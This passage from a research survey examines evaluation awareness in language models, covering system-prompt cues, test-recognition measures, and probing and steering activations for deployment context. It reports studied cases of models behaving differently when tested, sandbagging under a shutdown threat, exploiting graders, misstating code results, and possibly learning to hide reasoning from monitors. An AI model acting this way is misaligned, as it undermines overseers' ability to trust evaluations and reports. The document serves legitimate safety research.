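The most explicit cue is usually the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. If the prompt describes the model as a support assistant for a bank's customers, a human reader is likely. If it asks for a single number in a fixed format, a program will probably receive the answer. The model cannot verify that the prompt reflects its actual use, because a tester can copy the bank's prompt, and a developer may reuse a chat product's prompt in an unattended overnight job.

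A description in the system prompt can nevertheless have a large effect. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. (A *model organism* is a model deliberately trained to have a known property.) The sign appeared in 5 per cent of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but in 94 per cent when the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation. On WildChat, a collection of people's real conversations with a chatbot, the same addition raised the rate from 15 to 62 per cent. This model had been trained to follow a rule about evaluations, so the effect may well be smaller in ordinary models.

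The *chat template* is the set of special markers that separate the system's text, the user's text and the model's own. These markers show that somebody is using the model in its chat format, but not that a person is chatting with it. A developer can fill the user's slot with a person's question, a row from a spreadsheet or another model's output, and the markers will be identical.

Agents also receive definitions of the tools they can call. An email tool could carry text to a person, while a tool that writes rows to a database may pass it only to other software. The definition does not reveal whether the tool is real. In many tests, a program or a second language model invents the tool's results, and inconsistencies in those results can reveal the test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of the research, adds that the software around an agent exposes details such as directory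 structures and system configurations, which make tests easier to spot than in a chat. Some tools also return facts about the outside world, and a comment on *A framework for eval awareness* points out that developers would struggle to hide even the current date from a system with internet access.

But real tools also malfunction. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes testing a new model by having it continue the openings of real conversations, which seems to reduce evaluation awareness considerably. In the LessWrong discussion of *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, which presents the same method, one participant wrote that models tend to mention testing when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and that this also seems to happen in real use. If so, the failed check in the migration could make a model more likely to treat an ordinary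 night's work as a test.

The form of the request is another cue, although a model that recognises a test question may not recognise that it is being tested. Before Donnelly and colleagues retrained it, Qwen3.5-27B remarked in its written reasoning that a question looked like a test question in 34.5 per cent of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but never remarked that somebody was evaluating it. On HarmBench, it mentioned an intention to evaluate in 14 per cent of answers and the look of a test question in only 0.5 per cent. The format alone does not establish who is asking or why, since a student can paste an exam question into a chat window. The review of evaluation awareness describes work in which typos and a remark such as "my teacher sent me this" sharply reduced the awareness that models expressed.

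A request sometimes matches something the model saw in training. Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) quotes a passage from a programming benchmark in which Claude Fable 5 wrote that its task seemed to correspond to an existing change in Immich, an open-source project. The model then checked whether it had network access to look the change up. A model's instructions can reveal more than its environment does. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (2026), Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code and found little evaluation awareness. When it did occur, the usual cause was a prompt that encouraged the model to act as an agent with goals, rather than the surrounding code.

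A model can learn what happened to its earlier output only from the replies. If the next message quotes a phrase from the model's last answer, something must have processed that answer, but a simulated user can quote a phrase just as easily as a person can. A reply may also be an error message from a parser. When a model writes a one-off status report, it gets no reply before it finishes, so it lacks this evidence in the case where it would be most useful.

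### Tests and readers

Whether a run is a test and whether a person reads its output are separate questions, although researchers often treat them together. All four combinations occur:

| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| **A person reads the output** | *Human-read test:* a safety tester chats with the model and reads each answer | *Chat with a user:* someone asks an assistant how to word a letter to a landlord |
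| **No person reads the output** | *Automated test:* a script compares multiple-choice answers with a key | *Unattended pipeline:* a nightly job extracts totals from invoices and stores them in a database |

One run can fall into more than one cell. During the migration, the agent's commands went only to software, while its report went to the manager. The boundary between the rows is also uncertain in practice, because researchers read samples from automated tests, and companies keep logs that an engineer may open months later.

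Most experiments compare the two columns and bear on the rows only indirectly, since models that recognise a test may draw different conclusions about who or what will receive their text. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, while running a simulated vending business in the *Vending-Bench* test, reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were part of the simulation. It recognised the test and inferred that no real person would receive its output. By contrast, the review of evaluation awareness reports that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models, in its written reasoning, which at least suggests that it associated the test with particular people. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the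 grader wanted, though that grader may be a script.

Comparing the columns therefore cannot distinguish behaviour triggered by context from adaptation to an audience. If an agent reports the failed check only when its prompt mentions a benchmark, the mention may have triggered a style learned for tests, or it may have changed the network's representation of the reader from a busy manager to a careful auditor.

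### Measures of test recognition

Early work asked models directly whether an input came from a test or from deployment. Donnelly and colleagues trace this approach to the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 examples from 61 datasets as evaluation or deployment. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for humans. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation example receives a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen deployment example, so guessing would give 0.5.

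Classifying a finished transcript is a different task from recognising a test while taking it. The UK AI Security Institute compared these tasks using two Anthropic models, in results that Donnelly and colleagues quote from Anthropic. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without prompting less often than Opus 4.5, at a rate of 2.3 per cent compared with 11.0 per cent.

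The comparison shows that spontaneous mentions are a poor measure of what a model can recognise. Opus 4.6 may have recognised more tests and written about it less, but the question itself introduces the possibility of a test, and the model may consider it only then. A detection rate also means little without the rate of false alarms, because a model that labelled every interaction a test would detect every test. The AUC avoids this problem by taking both test and non-test transcripts into account.

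This matters for other figures that developers and testers publish. Hobbhahn reported that the share of runs with stated awareness rose from 1–2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. Forkast reported that Apollo Research more recently found stated awareness in 16 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 per cent in an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been aware less often or may have written about its awareness less often, and training can cause the latter. According to the review, Anthropic accidentally let the written reasoning of its models Mythos and Opus 4.7 affect their rewards in about 7.8 per cent of training episodes, which may have taught them to leave out remarks that a monitor would dislike.

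Reading activations, discussed below, is one way around this problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's documentation that such readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

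OpenAI also acknowledges the problem. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, discusses evaluation awareness alongside external validity, which is whether results from fixed tests carry over to real use. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

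### What changes when a model is told about a test

A model's response to being told that it is being tested can change quickly between versions. In a small experiment from November 2026, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a *honeypot*, a task that offers a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In one condition, the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it.

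peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and because such runs are expensive it tested only the line that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but after an objection from Tim Hua in the comments, peralice changed it and expressed doubt that the description was true. There was also a control, a programming task with exploitable flaws that nobody had planted as bait. Fable 5.2 cheated on that one. peralice concluded that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, even though it cheats much less on honeypots.

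Some of the model's lies nearly fooled a human reader. When peralice skimmed runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the model's account of its solutions sounded legitimate, so peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. But the model had slightly misstated the numbers in its code, and the difference mattered. As with the migration report, the reassuring text is not enough to show whether the network represented a reader.

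The added line labels the task as a test and also identifies behaviour as what is being measured, which comes close to a hint to behave well. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, separated these two kinds of information in a study at OpenAI. Their agents worked on long tasks and came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles that called for a safe decision. Stating only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating what the evaluation was for raised success rates substantially if the description was correct and lowered them if it was wrong.

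Hsu and Arnesen also compared the tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. For example, an agent might take a warning to be an obstacle it is meant to overcome. The link between wrong objectives and the gap is a correlation, though the experiment with stated objectives makes a causal connection plausible. These results also suggest that "the model behaves well because it is being watched" is too simple as a general account.

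Other results are mixed. The review describes a 2025 method in which Xiong and colleagues made test prompts look more like ordinary requests by shortening them and removing labels and formatting. Deception fell by an average of 25 per cent, so these models were less honest when the prompt looked like a test. Hobbhahn, by contrast, reported that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about evaluation from a model's reasoning and decreased when they inserted them. Donnelly and colleagues cite a later study by Knecht and colleagues, in which the same kind of editing had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

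These studies used different models and measured different behaviour, so they do not necessarily conflict. But editing written reasoning tests only the part of the process that the model writes down. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, an analysis of about 32,000 runs from six models, found that the framing of the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than any awareness expressed in the reasoning did. A cue can apparently affect the output even when the model does not write that the task is a test. Either a learned habit or an unverbalized representation of the deployment context could explain this.

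### Identifying the recipient

Much less research addresses who or what receives the text. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can identify another from its writing, an ability the paper calls *interlocutor awareness*. One model solved maths problems, completed code, summarised articles or answered questions about politics and values. A second model read a response and chose the first model's family from a list. The study covered five families: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral.

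Choi and colleagues report that models reliably identify members of their own family, often with more than 90 per cent accuracy. On the maths problems, however, GPT models had an F1 score of only 0.37 for recognising GPT. The F1 score combines recall, the share of GPT texts that a model labels GPT, with precision, the share of its GPT labels that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

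If the five families supplied equal numbers of texts, a model that always answered "GPT" would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.2 and an F1 score of 0.33. The result for maths is barely better, so a model's high accuracy on its own family may partly reflect a tendency to name that family whatever the text.

Recognising other families was harder, and GPT was the easiest of them to spot. Accuracy was 33.8 per cent for models released early enough for their output to be in the identifier's training data, and 14.9 per cent for newer ones. Random guessing among the five options would score 20 per cent. The identifiers could therefore infer very little about an unfamiliar model from a single response, though they all date from 2025 or earlier.

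Telling a model who would receive its output had clearer effects. In one experiment, a sender model wrote explanations to help a solver model with maths problems. When Choi and colleagues told the sender the solver's name instead of calling it "another agent", the accuracy of weaker solvers rose by up to 10 per cent, and senders gave them explanations with more structure, such as bullet points. Strong solvers hardly benefited. In another experiment, a model answered each question twice, once knowing which model would judge the answer and once not, and the judge chose between the two answers. Choi and colleagues conclude that models can adapt their answers to a named judge's preferences.

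In both conditions of the maths experiment, however, the recipient was a machine. Direct comparisons between human and machine recipients are rare. Adding one here would require changing whether the recipient is human while keeping the description of its ability the same. If the prompt simply replaced "another agent" with "a student", the sender might write more simply because it represents the student as less able at maths, whether or not it represents the student as a person.

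## Probing and steering internal features for deployment context

Replacing "another agent" with "a student" in a prompt may change the model's text, but we can't tell from the text what changed inside the network. To find that out, researchers have to locate the relevant state in the activations, usually starting from pairs of nearly identical prompts. For deployment context, several groups have used pairs such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", which come from work by Hua and colleagues.

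### Building a direction

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 such pairs. For each prompt x they recorded the activation vector a(x) at the last token, separately for each layer. Let x⁺ be the deployment prompt in a pair and x⁻ the evaluation prompt. The *difference-of-means direction* is then

v = average of [a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)] over all pairs, with v̂ = v / ‖v‖.

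Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, so v̂ has length 1. The score of a new prompt is the projection of its activation onto this direction:

s(x) = a(x) · v̂.

A high score means that the activation resembles those of the "real user" prompts. To steer, Heidari and colleagues replaced a(x) with

a(x) + α m v̂,

where m is the average length of the activation vectors in that layer and α sets the strength. At α = −1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation and points towards evaluation.

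Suppose that activations have two components and that there are two pairs of prompts. The deployment prompts give (5, 6) and (4, 7), and the evaluation prompts give (1, 3) and (2, 2). The differences are (4, 3) and (2, 5), so their mean is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The deployment prompts score 7.8 and 8.0, and the evaluation prompts score 3.0 and 2.8. A new prompt with activation (4, 5) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, which is closer to the deployment prompts. If m is 5, steering with α = −0.4 adds −2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, −1.6). The activation becomes (2.8, 3.4) and its score drops to 4.4, which is closer to the evaluation prompts.

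This pair of prompts changes both who is reading and whether the run is a test. The term "AI evaluator" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a person who evaluates AI or an AI that evaluates. Suppose that moving from a test to real use adds a vector t to the activations, and that moving from a machine reader to a human one adds a vector r. A pair that changes both gives v = t + r. If t and r are perpendicular and equally long, an unattended pipeline in real use and a test that a person reads will get the same score, halfway between the extremes. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether the network represents real use, a human reader or some of each. Most of the results below concern a "deployment direction" that could partly be a reader direction.

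### Separating tests from ordinary use

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with yes and no as lettered options. They appended each answer separately, recorded the activations at its letter, and took the difference between the two answers' average activations as a direction. With other datasets, such as true and false statements, they made six kinds of probe for each of the model's 80 layers, 480 in all.

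Nguyen and colleagues tested the probes on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and reported the AUROC (the AUC used above). Guessing gives 0.5, and a score well below 0.5 means the probe separates the two groups but labels them the wrong way round. The best probe of each kind scored between 0.642 and 0.829, and the four strongest came from layers 23 and 24. The probe built from the yes-or-no questions scored 0.816. A random direction in the same layer scored 0.517, a classifier that used only prompt length 0.584, and one that counted special characters 0.598. The researchers picked the best layers on the same dataset, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated, but the gap between the yes-or-no probe and these three baselines is too large for that to explain fully.

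Nguyen and colleagues then applied the yes-or-no probe to existing tests of deception. It classified every prompt in a set about insider trading as test-like, along with 94 per cent of those in a set about deliberate underperformance, 81 per cent in a role-playing set and 37 per cent in a set called AI Liar. They take this as a warning that safety tests look artificial to models. But the probe also wrongly flagged ordinary requests, such as one to find the two elements that do not repeat in an array, apparently because they resemble benchmark problems.

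Heidari and colleagues tested whether such a direction exists more widely, using six open-weight models from four families, with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. Their test prompts came from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, and their deployment prompts came from WildChat. In every model, the direction reached an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer, while random directions stayed close to 0.5 throughout.

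The result varied across layers and models. In several layers, particularly in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5. In Nemotron, the largest model, the last token separated the prompts only in the first few layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all the tokens instead, Nemotron's middle layers had an AUROC of about 0.3, meaning that the honesty tests scored as more deployment-like than the real conversations. The scores ran the other way on the maths and trivia benchmarks used for calibration, which should not happen if the feature meant "this is a test".

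The Olmo models are useful because their developers published copies from successive stages of training. The base model, which has only learned to predict text, already separated the prompts to some extent. Separation improved after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, and then changed little. From that stage on, the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

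A network can therefore acquire some version of this distinction without being rewarded for its effect on raters or users. This fits the argument above that predicting human writing requires attention to its circumstances. Later training seems to sharpen the distinction. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found a similar effect in behaviour when they asked 37 open-weight models to classify transcripts. Within a model family, versions trained to follow instructions beat their base models by 0.05 to 0.17 in AUROC, while a tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07.

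### Is it only the format?

Benchmark questions have lettered options, fixed templates and no small talk, so a probe could separate them from ordinary requests without detecting anything about testing. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this by varying format and context separately. It used four sets of prompts: benchmark questions, opening lines from a test of dialogue comprehension, real users' requests to ChatGPT, and similar requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. Devbunova trained two probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one in the usual way, on benchmark questions against users' requests, and the other on all four sets. The table gives the share of each set that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

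| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise benchmark format. Rewriting users' requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark template, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than style. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the users' requests, so prompt length cannot explain the result.

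She concludes from the second probe that the activations do contain a signal about context once training separates context from format. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because all the deployment prompts came from one collection of conversations and none of the evaluation prompts did, so the probe could have learned to recognise that collection. A perfect score on opening lines of dialogue is also suspicious, because those lines contain little that would reveal a test. Neither probe classified any of the harmful requests in the safety benchmarks HarmBench and AdvBench as evaluation.

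The models' own classifications have the same weakness. Nayan and colleagues gave Devbunova's prompts to 32 models and asked them to tell evaluation from deployment. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts. It correctly classified more than 90% of the benchmark-style test prompts but almost none of the deployment prompts in the same format.

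When they reworded questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, Gemma's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, but a probe they had trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that rewording disrupts the model's answers but leaves the internal distinction intact. However, the reworded questions keep their subject matter, so a probe that relied on subject matter would also score well.

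The objection about format applies differently to directions built from pairs of prompts that contrast "real user" with "AI evaluator", because both prompts in a pair have the same format. Format can still affect the test of such a direction when it compares honesty benchmarks with real conversations, which differ in length, topic and style. A better check is to build the direction from matched prompts and test it on other matched prompts with new wording.

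An independent researcher probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using pairs of prompts in which only a short phrase distinguished evaluation from deployment. In layer 24, the direction had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new questions with familiar phrases, but only 0.635 with unfamiliar phrases, no better than the controls. In layer 12, it still reached 0.898 with unfamiliar phrases. This is good evidence that the model has a modest representation of the framing that does not depend on format. It also shows that the direction from the layer with the highest score can merely reflect the experimenter's wording. However, the prompts all stated or strongly implied their context, which real tests seldom do.

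### Depth and size

Researchers disagree about whether larger models represent the distinction more strongly. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method of Nguyen and colleagues to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the AUROC's distance from 0.5 grew with size according to a power law, so each doubling of size multiplies that distance by the same factor. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis because of anomalous results and signs that the models had seen benchmark data in training. They also found that the AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B varied substantially with the chat template, so what a probe measures may depend partly on how the experimenter formats the input.

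*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. It compared each model's best probe with the model's own accuracy when asked to classify the same prompts. Depth is the position of the layer where the probe works best, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Model's own accuracy |
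|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
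| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

No power law fits these numbers. As the models get larger, the signal rises and falls in Qwen and steadily weakens in Gemma. In both families, the best layer is near the output in most of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest. Llama 3.2 does not follow this pattern, but Manek tested only two sizes, and the smaller one gave a usable answer to just 60 per cent of the questions.

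Manek suggests that small models may need most of their layers to turn local cues into a clear distinction, while large models encode it early as an abstract property of the whole prompt. But in the larger Qwen models, the probe is probably just responding to vocabulary. The 14B model has 48 layers, so the probe that works best, at a depth of 0.021, uses the first layer. Manek read the activations before that layer's attention had moved any information between tokens, so their average over the prompt depends only on which tokens occur in it. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the dataset, but those tests don't rule out a probe that relies on vocabulary.

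The best layer also depends on what the probe reads. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, trained probes on the reasoning that models write before they answer. They gave three models harmful requests in two versions, one with a plausible web address and one with an obviously fake address. A judge model marked passages such as "Perhaps the user is testing my compliance with such requests." Probes that averaged the activations over such passages distinguished them from ordinary reasoning with 93 to 95 per cent accuracy. Abdelnabi and Salem chose layers close to the output for steering. Those layers prepare the next word, so it isn't surprising that remarks about testing are easy to detect there. Many of the marked passages are also guesses about what the user wants, so a direction built from them could encode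 a belief about the person who wrote the prompt as much as one about the deployment.

### Internal scores and written remarks

If the direction represents the model's recognition of a test, we might expect prompts that score as more test-like to produce more remarks about testing. Heidari and colleagues checked this with 1,000 MASK prompts and three replies to each. GPT-5.4 rated how clearly each reply expressed awareness of being tested, on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 meant the reply expressed no awareness, and a 3 meant the model under study changed its reply because it believed somebody was evaluating it.

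The relationship was measured with Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranking of prompts by internal score with their ranking by the judge's score. It is 0 when the rankings are unrelated, 1 when they match exactly, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation stayed between −0.19 and 0.19 in every layer of all six models. The highest correlation for Qwen3-32B was 0.188, against 0.134 for a baseline of random directions, and in four of the models the real direction fell below that baseline. Mutual information, which can also detect irregular relationships, gave similar results.

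This test could have missed a relationship for two reasons. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies scored 0, and 99.8 per cent of Nemotron's did, so there was very little variation to predict. All the prompts also came from one benchmark, so they may have differed less from each other in how test-like they were than benchmark prompts differ from real conversations.

The judge's instructions also affected the results. With a looser scale from 0 to 100, the same judge model gave a positive score to between 57 and 67 per cent of replies from the later Olmo versions, compared with 3 to 6 per cent under the stricter instructions. Most of the additional replies contained reasoning about how to play an assigned role and did not mention a test. The correlation between the looser scores and the internal direction still never exceeded 0.17. Heidari and colleagues did not compare either version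 of the judge with human raters.

The weak correlation could therefore mean that the model recognises tests without writing this down, or that the direction has little to do with recognising tests. Nayan and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement between measures when comparing whole models. Among their six measures of evaluation awareness, only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. A model's ability to classify transcripts was unrelated to the strength of its internal signal.

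### What steering changes

Whether steering works is easier to judge with a model whose response to a test is already known. Donnelly and colleagues, in their account of related work, describe such a model, which Hua and colleagues trained to write type hints in Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes that mark, for instance, a variable as holding text, and they are harmless and easy to count. The model also learned to treat any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as a test. When Hua and colleagues steered it towards deployment, it wrote fewer type hints.

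This shows that a direction in activation space can control context-triggered behaviour in a model trained to behave that way, but not that ordinary models contain such a direction. The company's name was also a cue introduced in training, and Donnelly and colleagues built their section-sign model partly to avoid relying on such a cue.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studies a similar model organism but splits the direction into a context probe, which captures the situation the model is in, and a behaviour probe, which captures how the model responds to it. Steering with a context probe made the model act more as it would in an evaluation, without a matching increase in remarks about being evaluated. A network can therefore act on a representation of a test without mentioning the test. The experiments also suggest that when the model does write about the test, the remark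 reinforces the change in behaviour.

The most reliable effect of steering ordinary models is on what they write about tests. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards evaluation, the judge's average score on the 3-point scale rose by up to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. All three had started below 0.1. Results for Qwen3-32B were erratic, and at some settings it returned nothing. Pushing towards deployment had little effect, but the scores were already too low to fall much.

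Abdelnabi and Salem's baseline left more room for change in both directions, with QwQ-32B expressing awareness of a test in 17.7 per cent of its replies to their own requests. They steered the model by adding the probe's direction to the 800 rows of the MLP weights most similar to it. Steering towards awareness raised the share to 57.9 per cent, and steering away from it lowered the share to 0.81 per cent.

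These effects are large but may be shallow. The vector that Heidari and colleagues added comes from prompts that end in "evaluator", and at full strength it is as large as the activation itself. It could make the model talk about evaluation just as a vector from prompts about Paris would make it talk about Paris. They used random directions as controls for their classification and correlation results but not for steering, so some of the steering effect could come from disturbing the network.

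Nayan and colleagues compared their steering vectors with random ones. Steering a single layer barely affected how well their models classified transcripts, but steering three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct together had clear effects that random vectors did not. The model began to label every deployment prompt in the Situational Awareness Dataset as evaluation. The success rate of harmful requests also changed by 7.5 percentage points, falling when the model was steered towards deployment and rising when it was steered towards evaluation. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when peralice told it about a benchmark. Abdelnabi and Salem found that the effect on harmful requests varied between models and tasks. For example, steering Qwen3 away from test awareness doubled its rate of carrying out harmful tasks.

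Steering has been much less effective against *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance on a test. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and it answered 58.6 per cent correctly. They then told it that it was being evaluated and would be shut down if it seemed too competent, and accuracy dropped to 15.6 per cent. They measured steering by how much of the lost accuracy it restored:

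recovery = (accuracy with steering − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6).

Their probe directions recovered less than 5 per cent. One added passage, telling the model that it was in deployment and need not worry about a shutdown, recovered 83 per cent. Features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25 per cent, and most of the best ones concerned deception, testing or multiple-choice questions. But a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered nearly 22 per cent, which makes it doubtful that the other features worked because of their meaning. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the model's underperformance does not depend on the representation their probes found. The prompt explicitly told the model to get answers wrong, so it could comply without using any internal estimate of whether it was in a test.

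The researcher who tested unfamiliar phrases on Llama-3.1-8B got a similar result with better controls. Steering layer 12 from one extreme to the other changed accuracy under sandbagging instructions by only 1.8 percentage points, which was within the range produced by steering along 24 random directions. Steering layer 24 changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but accuracy moved the wrong way, and random vectors did the same. The probe also failed to predict which questions the model would deliberately get wrong, although two reasonable ways of identifying those questions agreed on only 54 per cent of them. The steering was weak and barely altered the model's output on harmless prompts, so stronger steering might have worked.

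### Directions that mix or only correlate

Steering sometimes changes behaviour, but the direction used can affect more than its label suggests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried steering Kimi-K2.5, the open-weight model that had shown the most evaluation awareness in its survey, with nine contrasts. Four came from Anthropic's documentation for Claude. Of those four, only fiction against reality worked on Kimi, and it affected both awareness and harmfulness. If a model behaves worse after such steering, it may have stopped treating the situation as a test, or the vector may have made it more harmful directly.

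Steering with a new contrast, based on nudging the model towards awareness of an evaluation, could raise or lower the awareness the model expressed, and it reduced harm at every strength tested. The paper suggests that this contrast captures how the model expresses awareness rather than harmfulness itself. However, if harm falls whether awareness rises or falls, the change in awareness cannot be what reduces it.

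Anthropic researchers found directions in Claude's activations that correspond to emotions such as desperation, and steering along them changed the model's behaviour. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes that the network may instead represent features of its situation, such as how few options remain, how likely it is that someone is monitoring, and whether consequences can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so an emotion direction would overlap with the network's representation of the situation and could influence behaviour through that overlap.

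Some of the evidence fits this reading. Steering towards desperation made Claude exploit flaws in its tasks more often, with no sign of desperation in its writing. Steering away from calm also increased the exploits, but the writing was visibly agitated. Someone who thinks the emotions themselves drive behaviour could reply that different emotions work differently, though Peiris objects that this makes their view hard to refute. The proposed test is to apply the emotion probes to episodes where Claude concealed what it had done. If features for concealment are active there and the emotion probes detect nothing, the important state lies outside the emotion directions.

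The same argument applies to deployment directions. Suppose a state along some direction u controls whether an agent reports a failed check, and a researcher has found a different direction v, where both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.3. Adding 10v moves the activations by 10 × 0.3 = 3 along u, which may be enough to change the report. But erasing v from an activation that consists of 10u leaves 10(u − 0.3v), whose component along u is 10 × (1 − 0.09) = 9.1, or 91 per cent of its original strength. Steering along v could therefore look like a success even though the model hardly uses v.

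Comparing steering with erasure is therefore more informative than steering alone. In the Llama-3.1-8B study, erasing the direction moved accuracy towards its honest level, but not enough to meet the standard the researcher had set in advance. Causal mediation, discussed below, is a more systematic way to check whether a cue affects behaviour through a particular state. For the migration report, the state that controls the model's behaviour might encode that mistakes would have serious consequences, that somebody will check the work, or that the recipient is a manager. All of these could overlap with a direction built from "real user" and "AI evaluator", and steering along that direction would not show which of them had changed the report.

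## Translating activations into words, and how far the translations can be trusted

A probe can find only the property its labels describe. Three newer methods turn an activation into words without researchers first having to collect labelled examples of a particular property. These methods could therefore reveal a state that nobody thought to look for, but they can also describe states that do not exist.

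### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed version. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made the compressed version a passage of English. Their *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation h, in a slot of its prompt where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes a description z of less than 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and computes an activation AR(z) from it. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

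L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²].

To report how well this works, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

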